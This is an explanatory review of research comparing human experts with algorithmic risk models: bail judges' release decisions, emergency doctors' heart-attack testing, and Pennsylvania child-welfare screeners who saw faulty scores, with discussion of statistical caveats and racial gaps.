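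The method assumes that the pattern among the judges continues up to a 100% release rate. That assumption would fail if even the most lenient judges detained a few very dangerous people, because releasing them would raise the misconduct rate more steeply than the pattern implies.

### Most judges did worse than the model

On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher among the defendants judges released than among those the model would have released at the same release rates, with a standard error of 0.5. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and roughly 20 more defendants committed misconduct than if the model had chosen which 830 to release.

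An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the model (standard error 6.1 points), and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random (standard error 14.1 points).

Doing worse than a lottery is less damning than it sounds, because when a court releases most defendants, even a good ranking can't change the average misconduct rate much. At the designers' cutoff, the model's misconduct rate is 13.8%, while a lottery's would be 14.7%. A judge therefore does worse than a lottery if their rate is more than 0.9 points above the model's. Still, the average gap between the judges and the model is 2.4 points, more than twice the model's advantage over the lottery.

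### Would releasing everyone have been better?

The study also found a misconduct rate of 15.9% among the people judges released, higher than the estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. This is odd because jailing people is supposed to remove the most dangerous defendants and leave a safer group outside.

This can happen only if the people in jail were safer than the people released. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 830, and about 132 of those (16%) got into trouble. If releasing all 1,000 would have brought the total to 147, only 15 of the 170 people in jail (about 9%) would have got into trouble.

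The 9% figure is hard to accept at face value. The model had recommended detention for about four in ten of the people in jail. When judges released people with that recommendation, 29% got into trouble. For the 9% to be right, judges would have had to keep the safer high-risk defendants in jail and release the more dangerous ones.

Statistical error is a more likely explanation for at least part of the result. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0, so the true rate could easily be 16%. This estimate also depends more on the extrapolation than the other estimates, because it includes the highest-scoring defendants, whom even lenient judges often jailed. The two rates are also calculated slightly differently, since only the 14.7% adjusts for differences between shifts.

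Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year. The evidence that many of these people were jailed for little benefit is stronger than the evidence that misconduct rates would fall. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but the people they released did not have a lower misconduct rate. For each additional percentage point of defendants released, the misconduct rate changed by −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.08. If judges jailed the most dangerous people first, the misconduct rate would rise with the release rate, because the additional people released would be more dangerous.

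### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the model is below 0.9. Since about 90% of all judges do worse, this cutoff selects judges whose records look more promising than usual, not only the 10% who beat the model. As a group, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the model's (standard error 0.7), while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher (standard error 0.5).

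The two groups of judges overrode the model about equally often, so the high-skill judges were not simply more obedient to it. Both groups also released nearly the same share of defendants at each risk score and gave similar weight to the recorded facts.

Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two imitations used only the facts that go into the risk model. They performed almost identically, and a little worse than the risk model. The low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than their imitation, which matches the New York result, but the high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than theirs. Whatever the high-skill judges added to the recorded facts improved their decisions on balance. Part of this contrast may be luck, because the researchers had sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared.

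Part of the difference is in how judges used the other facts in the report. Low-skill judges were 9.1 points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, compared with 3.3 points for high-skill judges. An out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct. The aggravating factors that pretrial officers note, such as a threat to others, do predict misconduct. But after controlling for the officer's recommendation and other facts, low-skill judges were slightly more likely to release people with those factors.

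These habits explain only a small part of the gap. Poor use of the recorded facts accounts for 0.7 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points, or 1.0 when the other facts in the report are included. The researchers found no pattern in the departures behind the remaining 2.5 points, which is consistent with noise. The high-skill judges' advantage is just as hard to explain. They may have read the detailed charges well or combined facts in ways the imitation did not capture.

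A judge may depart from her usual pattern for a reason that the data do not contain. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they built a large set of simple decision rules that fitted her decisions well, then picked out the cases that none of the rules could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. They checked the records for a sample of these cases and found a cause every time. The data contained an error, the defendant faced charges outside the county, or the magistrate had mentioned a detail missing from the data.

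A risk model that used the same data would also have missed those facts, so some of the magistrates' departures were probably justified. But Manchanda and colleagues did not examine what defendants did after release, and a judge's reason for a decision is not always a good one. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' departures made their decisions less accurate, whatever their reasons.

### After a violent arrest in another case

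One bad reason for an override is a shocking event unrelated to the defendant. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge had usually released that person, so the case provides almost no information about the next defendant.

Even so, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts (standard error 1.7). The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. It came mainly from low-skill judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rate did not fall. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, shows that low-skill judges' release rate was lowest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points below its earlier level.

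The misconduct rate among the people judges still released hardly changed, although the estimate is imprecise. It should have fallen if judges had learned something from the case and become more careful. The model would have released most of the additional people they jailed. The release rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants but only 0.7 points for white defendants. This fits the models of salience and representativeness.

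This is the study's clearest evidence that a psychological error causes bad overrides, because researchers know when each event happened and can compare the same judge's decisions before and after it. The contrast between the two groups of judges is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

### Bail conditions, survey answers and past careers

The two groups also set different conditions for release. Low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money. High-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision by a pretrial officer and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment.

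This complicates the interpretation of Δ, which relies on the assumption that a defendant would behave the same way whoever released him. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a low misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. Her discretion would still be valuable, but for helping defendants rather than for choosing the right ones to release. The model can assign only check-ins, so it cannot provide the same help.

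The researchers also asked judges how much various facts mattered when they decided whether to require money, and 28 of the 62 answered. High-skill judges were 19.0 points less likely to give above-average importance to race and gender, and 16.4 points more likely to give it to facts such as mental health, drug use and financial resources. Both differences are only about twice their standard errors. The answers fit the court records, but judges may not know what influences them, and few people would admit to relying heavily on race.

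High-skill judges did not differ from the others in experience, gender, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be high-skill judges (standard error 11.8). With eight traits tested on 62 people, one result this strong could be due to chance. But the link was stronger when the researchers used each judge's Δ instead of two groups. Former officers' misconduct rates were 2.5 percentage points higher relative to the model's (standard error 0.7). Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide fast without considering alternatives, but the data cannot confirm this.

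### How much depends on the extrapolation

Without the extrapolation, the study would show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the model. The figure would be 0% if every jailed defendant would have got into trouble when released, and 98% if none would have.

Both extremes are very unlikely, and random assignment rules out much of the range. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the worst about the few defendants whom even that judge jailed. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the model. The finding holds because some judges released everyone with a low score, which leaves few outcomes to guess.

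Other versions show that the comparison with the model is much more robust than the comparison with a lottery.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the model | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Extrapolation mainly from the most lenient judges | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for differences between shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
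| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants with felony charges | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants with other charges | 81% | 80% |

In every version of the analysis, at least three-quarters of judges do worse than the model. The share who do worse than chance ranges from 14% to 92%, so the claim that most judges could improve by tossing a coin is weak. For felony defendants, where mistakes are likely to matter most, most judges do better than chance.

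The 90% also includes a correction for luck. In the raw figures, 76% of the 62 judges did worse than the model, and about 15 seemed to do better. But a judge with few cases can easily do well by chance. The correction moves each judge's result towards the average, which is worse than the model's result, so most of those 15 judges are then estimated to have probably done worse than the model too. It assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve. A method without that assumption gave 92%.

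With a standard error of 6.1 points, the share of judges who beat the model could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20%. The share also depends on which model the judges are compared with. When Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated model from the same facts, using the method from New York, the share of judges who beat it fell to 5%.

### Arrests and other aims

About three-quarters of the released defendants who were arrested again or missed court were only arrested again, so the main result depends heavily on whom the police arrest. Suppose a judge knows that police in one neighbourhood arrest people for trivial things, and she releases defendants from there despite their high risk scores. Many are arrested again, so she looks unskilled, although she may have been right about the danger they posed.

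This is unlikely to explain the main finding, because police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a serious assault, and even more judges did worse than the model on violent crime. The judges did better on missed court dates, which don't depend on new arrests at all, but an estimated 76% still did worse than the model.

Judges may also have pursued aims that the law does not allow. If they cared more about serious crimes than missed court dates, for example, the main measure would be unfair to them. The researchers therefore weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the model. When they split defendants by race, age, education or type of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. A desire for racial fairness doesn't explain the result either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release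 than the model among defendants with the same risk, but these judges also tended to be the better predictors.

These tests can't rule out every other aim. A judge who releases parents so that they can look after their children might do so in every group. There is also evidence that judges think about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. The judges presumably had not become better at predicting misconduct for a few weeks, but they had more to lose from releasing the wrong person.

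A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Albright, compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can, for instance, point to the tool if a release goes wrong.

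Fear of blame does not excuse a bad override, since the defendant still goes to jail for no good reason. But it calls for a different remedy, because training in probability would not help a judge who already knows that the defendant is probably safe and jails him to protect herself.

### Which judges should keep their discretion?

If 10% of judges improve on the model, a court might want to let them override it and restrict the others, but it would need to know which judges they are. The differences between judges seem to persist partly over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and compared the results for the 54 judges with enough cases. If one judge's expected misconduct rate relative to the model was 1 point higher than another's based on the earlier half, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the later half (standard error 0.27).

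This is good evidence that skill exists, but it is little help in assessing individual judges. The earlier results explained only 8% of the variation in the later ones, because luck plays a large part in any one judge's record. An average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives that rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it could easily be 3 points too high or too low, which is more than the average gap between judges and the model. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many cases, or well over a decade of decisions at the same pace. The researchers describe their estimates for single judges as generally too imprecise to identify how well each one performs.

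A judge has even less information about her own overrides, because she has no reason to calculate what the model would have achieved at her release rate. Her confidence in them is therefore weak evidence that she belongs to the 10%.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who later got into trouble, including facts that the model does not use. On its own, this could mislead judges, like the clinician who remembers his suicidal patients and forgets the others. If many of the people who got into trouble had no telephone, a judge might start jailing defendants without one, even if most such defendants came back to court. The feedback would also have to cover the releases that went well.

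## Emergency doctors and tests for heart attack

Emergency doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack, much as judges choose whom to jail. A judge never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but if an untested patient has a heart attack a week after going home, hospital and death records will often show it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such records to find out whether doctors were right when their decisions departed from a risk model's predictions. Like the judges in New York, the doctors never saw the model's scores, so these departures were not overrides.

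### Whom to test

The heart attacks discussed here are caused by a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Symptoms can be as slight as nausea or a mild squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux or a strained muscle can also cause. A doctor who suspects a blockage first orders two cheap tests: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

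Neither check can confirm a blockage. That requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. The procedure costs about $28,000 and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. A cardiologist who finds a blockage can open it immediately with a small metal tube called a stent. Doctors can first order a stress test, which costs about $4,000 and shows how the heart copes with exercise, but a patient who tests positive still needs catheterization. Mullainathan and Obermeyer count either procedure as a test.

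The study covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. It excluded people aged 80 or over and people with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, who might gain little from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or open-heart surgery.

The risk model combines boosted decision trees, which the New York model also used, with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. It uses 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit, such as past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom recorded at the front desk. The researchers trained it to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, and they evaluated doctors' decisions mostly using patients whose records they had not used for training.

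### Mistake or superior knowledge?

When the model gives a patient a high risk and the doctor orders no test, she may have overlooked the danger, or she may have seen a normal ECG or heard that the pain began when the patient lifted a sofa. Neither fact is available to the model, which was trained mainly on patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

Taking the model's predictions at face value would be badly misleading. Among the patients set aside to check the model, doctors' tests led to treatment for 266. The model implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would have led to treatment for 2,738 more. A leading hospital is unlikely to miss ten times as many blockages as it finds. When the researchers added the ECG recording for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors clearly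 had useful information that the model lacked.

The researchers therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors by what happened to each group. Two patterns would reveal a mistake:

- Doctors test a group, but the tests rarely find anything to treat.
- Doctors leave a group untested, and many of its members soon have heart attacks or die.

If doctors had good reasons not to test patients whom the model rated as high-risk, most of those untested patients should have been fine. An inaccurate model does not invalidate this method, because it would only make high-risk groups harder to find.

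### Tests that rarely helped

Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk, then applied the same cutoffs to everyone else.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients tested | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.2% | 1.1% | $1,352,466 |
| Second | 1.7% | 3.6% | $318,603 |
| Third | 4.7% | 7.0% | $192,482 |
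| Fourth | 8.8% | 16.8% | $114,146 |
| Highest | 38.3% | 42.9% | $46,017 |
| All patients | 2.9% | 14.6% | $89,714 |

Health economists often accept costs of up to $150,000 per year of life gained. By that limit, testing as a whole looks like good value, but 62% of the tests exceed it. These figures assume that treatment prevents 25% of the harm from a blockage. Assuming 20% or 30% would not move any of the five groups across the limit.

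### Patients who went without a test

The table also shows that doctors tested only 38% of the patients with the highest predicted risk. To judge the decisions not to test the others, the researchers counted how many of them had a heart attack, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or died within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%.

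The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But the rate was 15.6% in the top tenth of predicted risk and 6.8% in the next tenth. The cutoffs for these tenths come from tested patients, so the top two contain only 0.9% of untested patients. Rates were high enough to justify considering a test in the top four tenths, which contain 6.9% of untested patients.

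Hospitals have a financial reason to record serious diagnoses, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a diagnosed heart attack only if a blood test also showed raised troponin. Kidney failure can raise troponin too, but high-risk patients still had high rates of heart attack when the researchers required much higher levels in their 2021 appendix.

Deaths are a bigger difficulty because the count includes deaths from any cause. In the riskiest quarter of untested patients, 3.3% died within 30 days, and some of them may have died of something no heart test would have found. Still, 4.9% of that group had a diagnosed heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm, which is more than twice the threshold even without counting any other deaths. The true figure may be higher, since the records miss patients who went to a different hospital, and a large one was two blocks away.

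The doctors might also have recognised the danger but judged the patient too frail for invasive treatment. They would still have ordered an ECG for such a patient, because it is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs. Yet 19.1% of the patients in the riskiest quarter had neither a test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of these had an adverse event. That is lower than the 7.5% rate among all untested patients in that quarter, so doctors' suspicions were informative, but the patients they never suspected were still at higher risk than the guidelines allow.

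### Busy and quiet shifts

None of this proves that a test would have helped, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for more direct evidence in differences between shifts. The staff who receive patients, mostly nurses, influence what doctors do, for instance by mentioning that someone with chest pain was sweating. Doctors therefore test more on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose who is on duty.

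For each patient, the researchers calculated how often doctors tested the other patients who came in on the same shift. They then compared patients with the same predicted risk who arrived at the same hour on the same day of the week. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

Across all patients, more testing had no detectable effect on deaths over the following year. But among the riskiest fifth, 7.7% of whom died within a year, mortality was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

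This effect is suspiciously large. Doctors tested 32.3% of the riskiest patients on the quarter of shifts with the most testing and 5.8% on the quarter with the least. If that difference of 26.5 points produced the whole gain, about one in ten additional tests saved a life within a year. The assumptions behind the paper's cost figures imply a rate closer to one in fifty, since 43% of tests in this group lead to treatment, about a fifth of heart attacks are fatal, and treatment prevents about a quarter of the harm. The margin of error includes a benefit that small. More testing was also associated with slightly more deaths among the lowest-risk patients, who have so few tests that the tests are unlikely to be the cause. The comparison of shifts supports the claim that high-risk patients benefit from testing, but it is weak evidence of how much they benefit.

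The number of patients whom doctors miss is also hard to estimate. Estimates of the worthwhile tests that doctors fail to order range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they now order. The low estimate includes only the riskiest fifth of patients, and the high one includes everyone for whom a test looks like good value. Neither includes patients who would not have been tested on any shift. A 2021 draft by Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave a single figure of 61%.

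The researchers found both errors again in 4.4 million emergency visits by people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. They estimated that 52.6% of tests were poor value and that the missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of the tests done. The insurance records contain no ECG or troponin results, so this evidence about untested patients is weaker.

### Why payment cannot explain both errors

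American hospitals earn money from tests, and health economists have usually blamed needless testing on this. A simplified version of the paper's model shows why payment is not enough. Let r be a patient's true risk of a blockage, g the doctor's estimate of that risk, c the cost of a test and t the net benefit of treating a blockage. If tests were perfectly accurate, a test would be worthwhile when

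r > c / t.

A doctor who gains an amount m from ordering the test will order it when

g > (c − m) / t.

Suppose a test costs $10,000 and treating a blockage is worth $100,000, so the right cutoff is 10%. If the doctor gains $4,000 per test, her cutoff falls to 6%. That would explain why she tests a patient with a 7% risk, but not why she sends home a patient with a 15% risk. A penalty for testing would raise her cutoff, which could explain the second decision but not the first. If her risk estimate g is wrong, she can make both mistakes under any payment scheme.

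Low-testing shifts tested the lowest-risk patients 87% less often than high-testing shifts did, and the highest-risk patients 82% less often. If the shifts had differed only in their cutoffs, the low-testing ones would mainly have dropped low-risk patients. Different incentives among doctors therefore seem unlikely to explain why both errors occur in one hospital. The stricter judges in New York similarly jailed additional people from the whole range of risk.

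Paying doctors to test less would probably cut valuable tests along with wasteful ones. In a cautious simulation of better-targeted testing, the number of tests fell by 47%, but 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors do not currently test.

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) found a similar problem in scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors did not aim the scans at the highest-risk patients, which reduced the share of positive results by a third. The researchers estimated that testing the wrong patients did more damage than testing too many.

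### Too few clues, and too much weight on chest pain

Two predictors will sometimes disagree by chance, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer first checked how much disagreement to expect. They trained two models on separate halves of the data and treated one as if it were a doctor. That model identified the other model's high-risk patients far better than the real doctors did. They then ran what they describe as an exploratory analysis, looking for patterns in how the doctors' decisions departed from predicted risk.

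To measure how complicated the doctors' reasoning was, the researchers built a series of LASSO models that used up to 1,500 facts. They fitted each model to test results, then checked how well it matched doctors' decisions. The model that best predicted treatment after a test used 224 facts, while the one that best predicted whom doctors would test used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict test results but had no detectable connection with doctors' decisions. Doctors gave the 49 facts roughly the right weights, but they seem to err by neglecting many small clues that matter only together.

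Dawes, Faust and Meehl had suggested the opposite, that experts do worse than formulas because they make prediction too complicated. The result also shows a limit to Gigerenzer's case for simple rules, at least where a computer has thousands of past cases to learn from. But the comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers could check predictions of test results only among tested patients, but they checked predictions of doctors' decisions among all patients. A complicated model fitted to tested patients may simply work less well for untested ones.

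To test for salience, they made a separate risk estimate from symptoms alone. If doctors weighed symptoms correctly, this estimate would not help predict which patients doctors tested once the full predicted risk was known. But patients in the top quarter of symptom risk were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same full predicted risk. Doctors also gave too much weight to demographics such as age, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs.

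The researchers used the ratio from the stereotypes model to measure how representative each symptom was of heart attack. The ratio compares how common a symptom is among patients with a heart attack with how common it is among patients in general. It was 9.3 for chest pain, 2.2 for shortness of breath, 0.3 for nausea and 0.1 for abdominal pain. Nine symptoms had a ratio above 1, and a risk estimate based on those nine accounted for most of the excess weight that doctors put on symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk.

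This stereotype is partly right, since 691 of the 1,069 patients who needed treatment had come in with chest pain. But 16 had come in with abdominal pain, 8 with dizziness and 4 with a foot or ankle complaint, and a doctor who looks only for the typical symptoms will miss patients like these.

Tversky, Kahneman and Bordalo and colleagues would predict this pattern, and it appears among trained experts whose decisions affect whether people live. It is weaker evidence about how doctors think. Chest pain is both the most striking symptom and a very typical one, so it is hard to tell which quality influences doctors. Doctors may also test people with chest pain for fear of a lawsuit, since missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to Obermeyer's slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. Doctors also hear patients describe the pain, while the model has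 only a label from the front desk.

### Trials in which doctors saw a score

These findings concern doctors who decided without a risk score. In trials, giving doctors a score has changed some decisions, but the trials have not yet shown that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks.

The RAPIDxAI trial randomly assigned 12 Australian emergency departments to use an AI tool or continue as usual. The tool estimated the probability of different kinds of heart damage and recommended treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), 26.0% of patients in the AI group and 26.4% in the usual-care group died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble within six months. But among patients without the kind of heart attack that a blocked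 artery causes, 5.2% in the AI group had an invasive X-ray of the arteries, compared with 9.4% under usual care. Deaths and heart attacks in the first 30 days were no more common in the AI group.

This fits the finding that doctors order needless tests. It provides little evidence about patients whom doctors overlook, because all 3,029 people in the trial already had raised troponin and a suspected heart problem.

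An accurate risk score may barely change treatment. ReachMD, a medical news site, describes a trial in Maastricht of a general score that predicted how emergency patients would fare. The score had an AUC of 0.84, but it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Doctors saw the score after they had made a preliminary plan, and a doctor can know that a patient is in danger without knowing what to do about it. Shroff and Hui reported in *Using HEART score to risk stratify patients with chest pain is safe* (2017) that an older trial of the HEART score, a short checklist for chest pain, found that it was safe but that doctors underused it.

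Hospital routines can matter as much as doctors' judgement. A 2026 study of 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals compared the usual three-hour troponin rule with one that gives an answer after one hour. These are testing rules rather than risk models. CLP Magazine reports that the faster rule was equally safe but patients did not leave any sooner.

Newer risk models look accurate on past records. One from Taiwan, described in *First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage* (2026), could rule out the most common type of heart attack in 48.3% of patients after a single blood draw. Roughly 12 in every 1,000 of the patients it ruled out would be having that type of heart attack. But every patient in the study had already had a troponin test, so the model could not have found people whose doctors never suspected a heart problem. NBER describes a forthcoming trial,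 HeartSpot, that will give emergency departments a model for deciding whom to test and will measure whether care and patients' health improve.

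## A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania that sometimes showed the wrong score

Court and hospital records don't normally show whether an expert who departed from a risk model had seen a faulty score. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault lasting about a year and a half made the child-welfare hotline display some scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could identify the faulty scores because they later obtained the ones that workers should have seen.

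### What call screeners decide

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. A wrong decision either puts a family through a needless, intrusive investigation or leaves a child at risk.

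Since August 2016, screeners have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works. The tool contains two risk models, which its developers trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other the probability that someone will report the child again. Each model ranks children on a scale from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

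The models use county records about the children and adults involved, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public benefits. They don't use what the caller has just said, so screeners always have some information that the models lack. One model predicts removal and the other predicts a new report. Neither predicts abuse itself, because officials decide on removal and a new report depends on somebody making a call.

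If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, workers can decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. They did so for about a third of the flagged reports that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied.

### Decisions when the score was wrong

Some scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher. A family with a long record could then look as if it had a short one. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

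De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. They left out reports on families already under investigation and reports the county had to investigate by law, such as those about sexual abuse. That left 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

The researchers first checked that the tool influenced decisions, since workers who ignored every score would also have ignored the wrong ones. Workers screened in about 45% of reports before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. They screened in 71% of the reports whose corrected score was high enough for the flag, up from 58% before the tool.

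The main test compares reports with the same displayed score. Workers treated these reports differently depending on whether the score was correct, which they would not have done if they had relied on the score alone. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. They also screened in reports that should have been flagged at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

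The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged in error. At lower scores, they treated reports with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

Workers seem to have been right to worry about the families whose displayed scores were too low. In the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case and offered services after more than half of the investigations of these families, compared with 15% of other investigations.

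### What the workers knew

Workers must have used something other than the displayed score to judge which reports were more serious. They could have used private information from the call, or the county records, which they could still open and which contained the correct figures. A worker who noticed several earlier reports in those records could have made up for the fault without knowing anything that a properly working model would have missed. The study therefore shows that workers used information the displayed score lacked, but not that they could improve on a correct score.

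In a second paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the same researchers compared reports with equal corrected scores and similar allegations. The odds that workers screened in a report were about 1.7 times as high if its displayed score had been too low as if it had been right. Among screened-in reports, the odds that the county offered services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. Workers thus seem to have responded to danger that even the corrected score did not fully capture.

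This comparison is less clean than an experiment because the fault did not affect scores at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict which scores it would affect from other facts about the case. The errors were also mostly small, with only 10% of cases off by more than 5 points, so the study provides little evidence about how workers would handle a badly wrong score.

Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged. Workers seemed more likely to screen these in than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This may be a sign of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, but 41 reports are too few to be sure. Workers may also have doubted the flag but decided that asking a supervisor for an exception was not worth the trouble.

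Nobody measured whether these decisions made the children safer. An offer of services is a judgement by another employee of the same agency, and it is known only for families the agency investigated. The screeners had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have used the tool since starting the job would be as good at noticing its mistakes.

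### Racial gaps

Workers' discretion could help correct an unfair score or reintroduce prejudice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

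The county then sent the team better data, and the team repeated its analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the team's corrected figures for individual children next to Fogliato and colleagues' figures for whole reports.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) | Reports with a Black child screened in | Other reports screened in | Gap (points) |
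|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Following the rule in the first analysis would have meant investigating more children than the workers did, which could have affected the gap. But investigating only the 26% of children with the flag would still have resulted in a gap of 11.7 points, and Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant.

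Both analyses show that workers using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, but by these figures the gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a 2026 paper on the same tool, found that it narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. The evidence on whether the tool helped is therefore mixed, but none of these studies found that it widened the gaps.

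A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because a real difference in danger would justify a gap in investigations. Workers told Cheng and colleagues that the score exaggerated the danger in families who relied on public services, because county records contain less about families with private insurance and therapists. Some also said that people report Black families too readily. If the workers are right, part of the tool's gap comes from how the county collects its data. One supervisor said that narrowing the gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

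The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. They had counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, although an investigation itself affects the chance of both. A coin toss would be right half the time by this measure, so the measure is a poor basis for choosing between the tool and the workers.

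### A trial that measured harm to children

A randomized trial in a large Colorado county used hospital records to measure what the Allegheny studies could not. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool from the same developers on 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. They could look up a risk score for about half of the households, chosen at random. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk that the child would go into foster care within two years. Using it was voluntary, but the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

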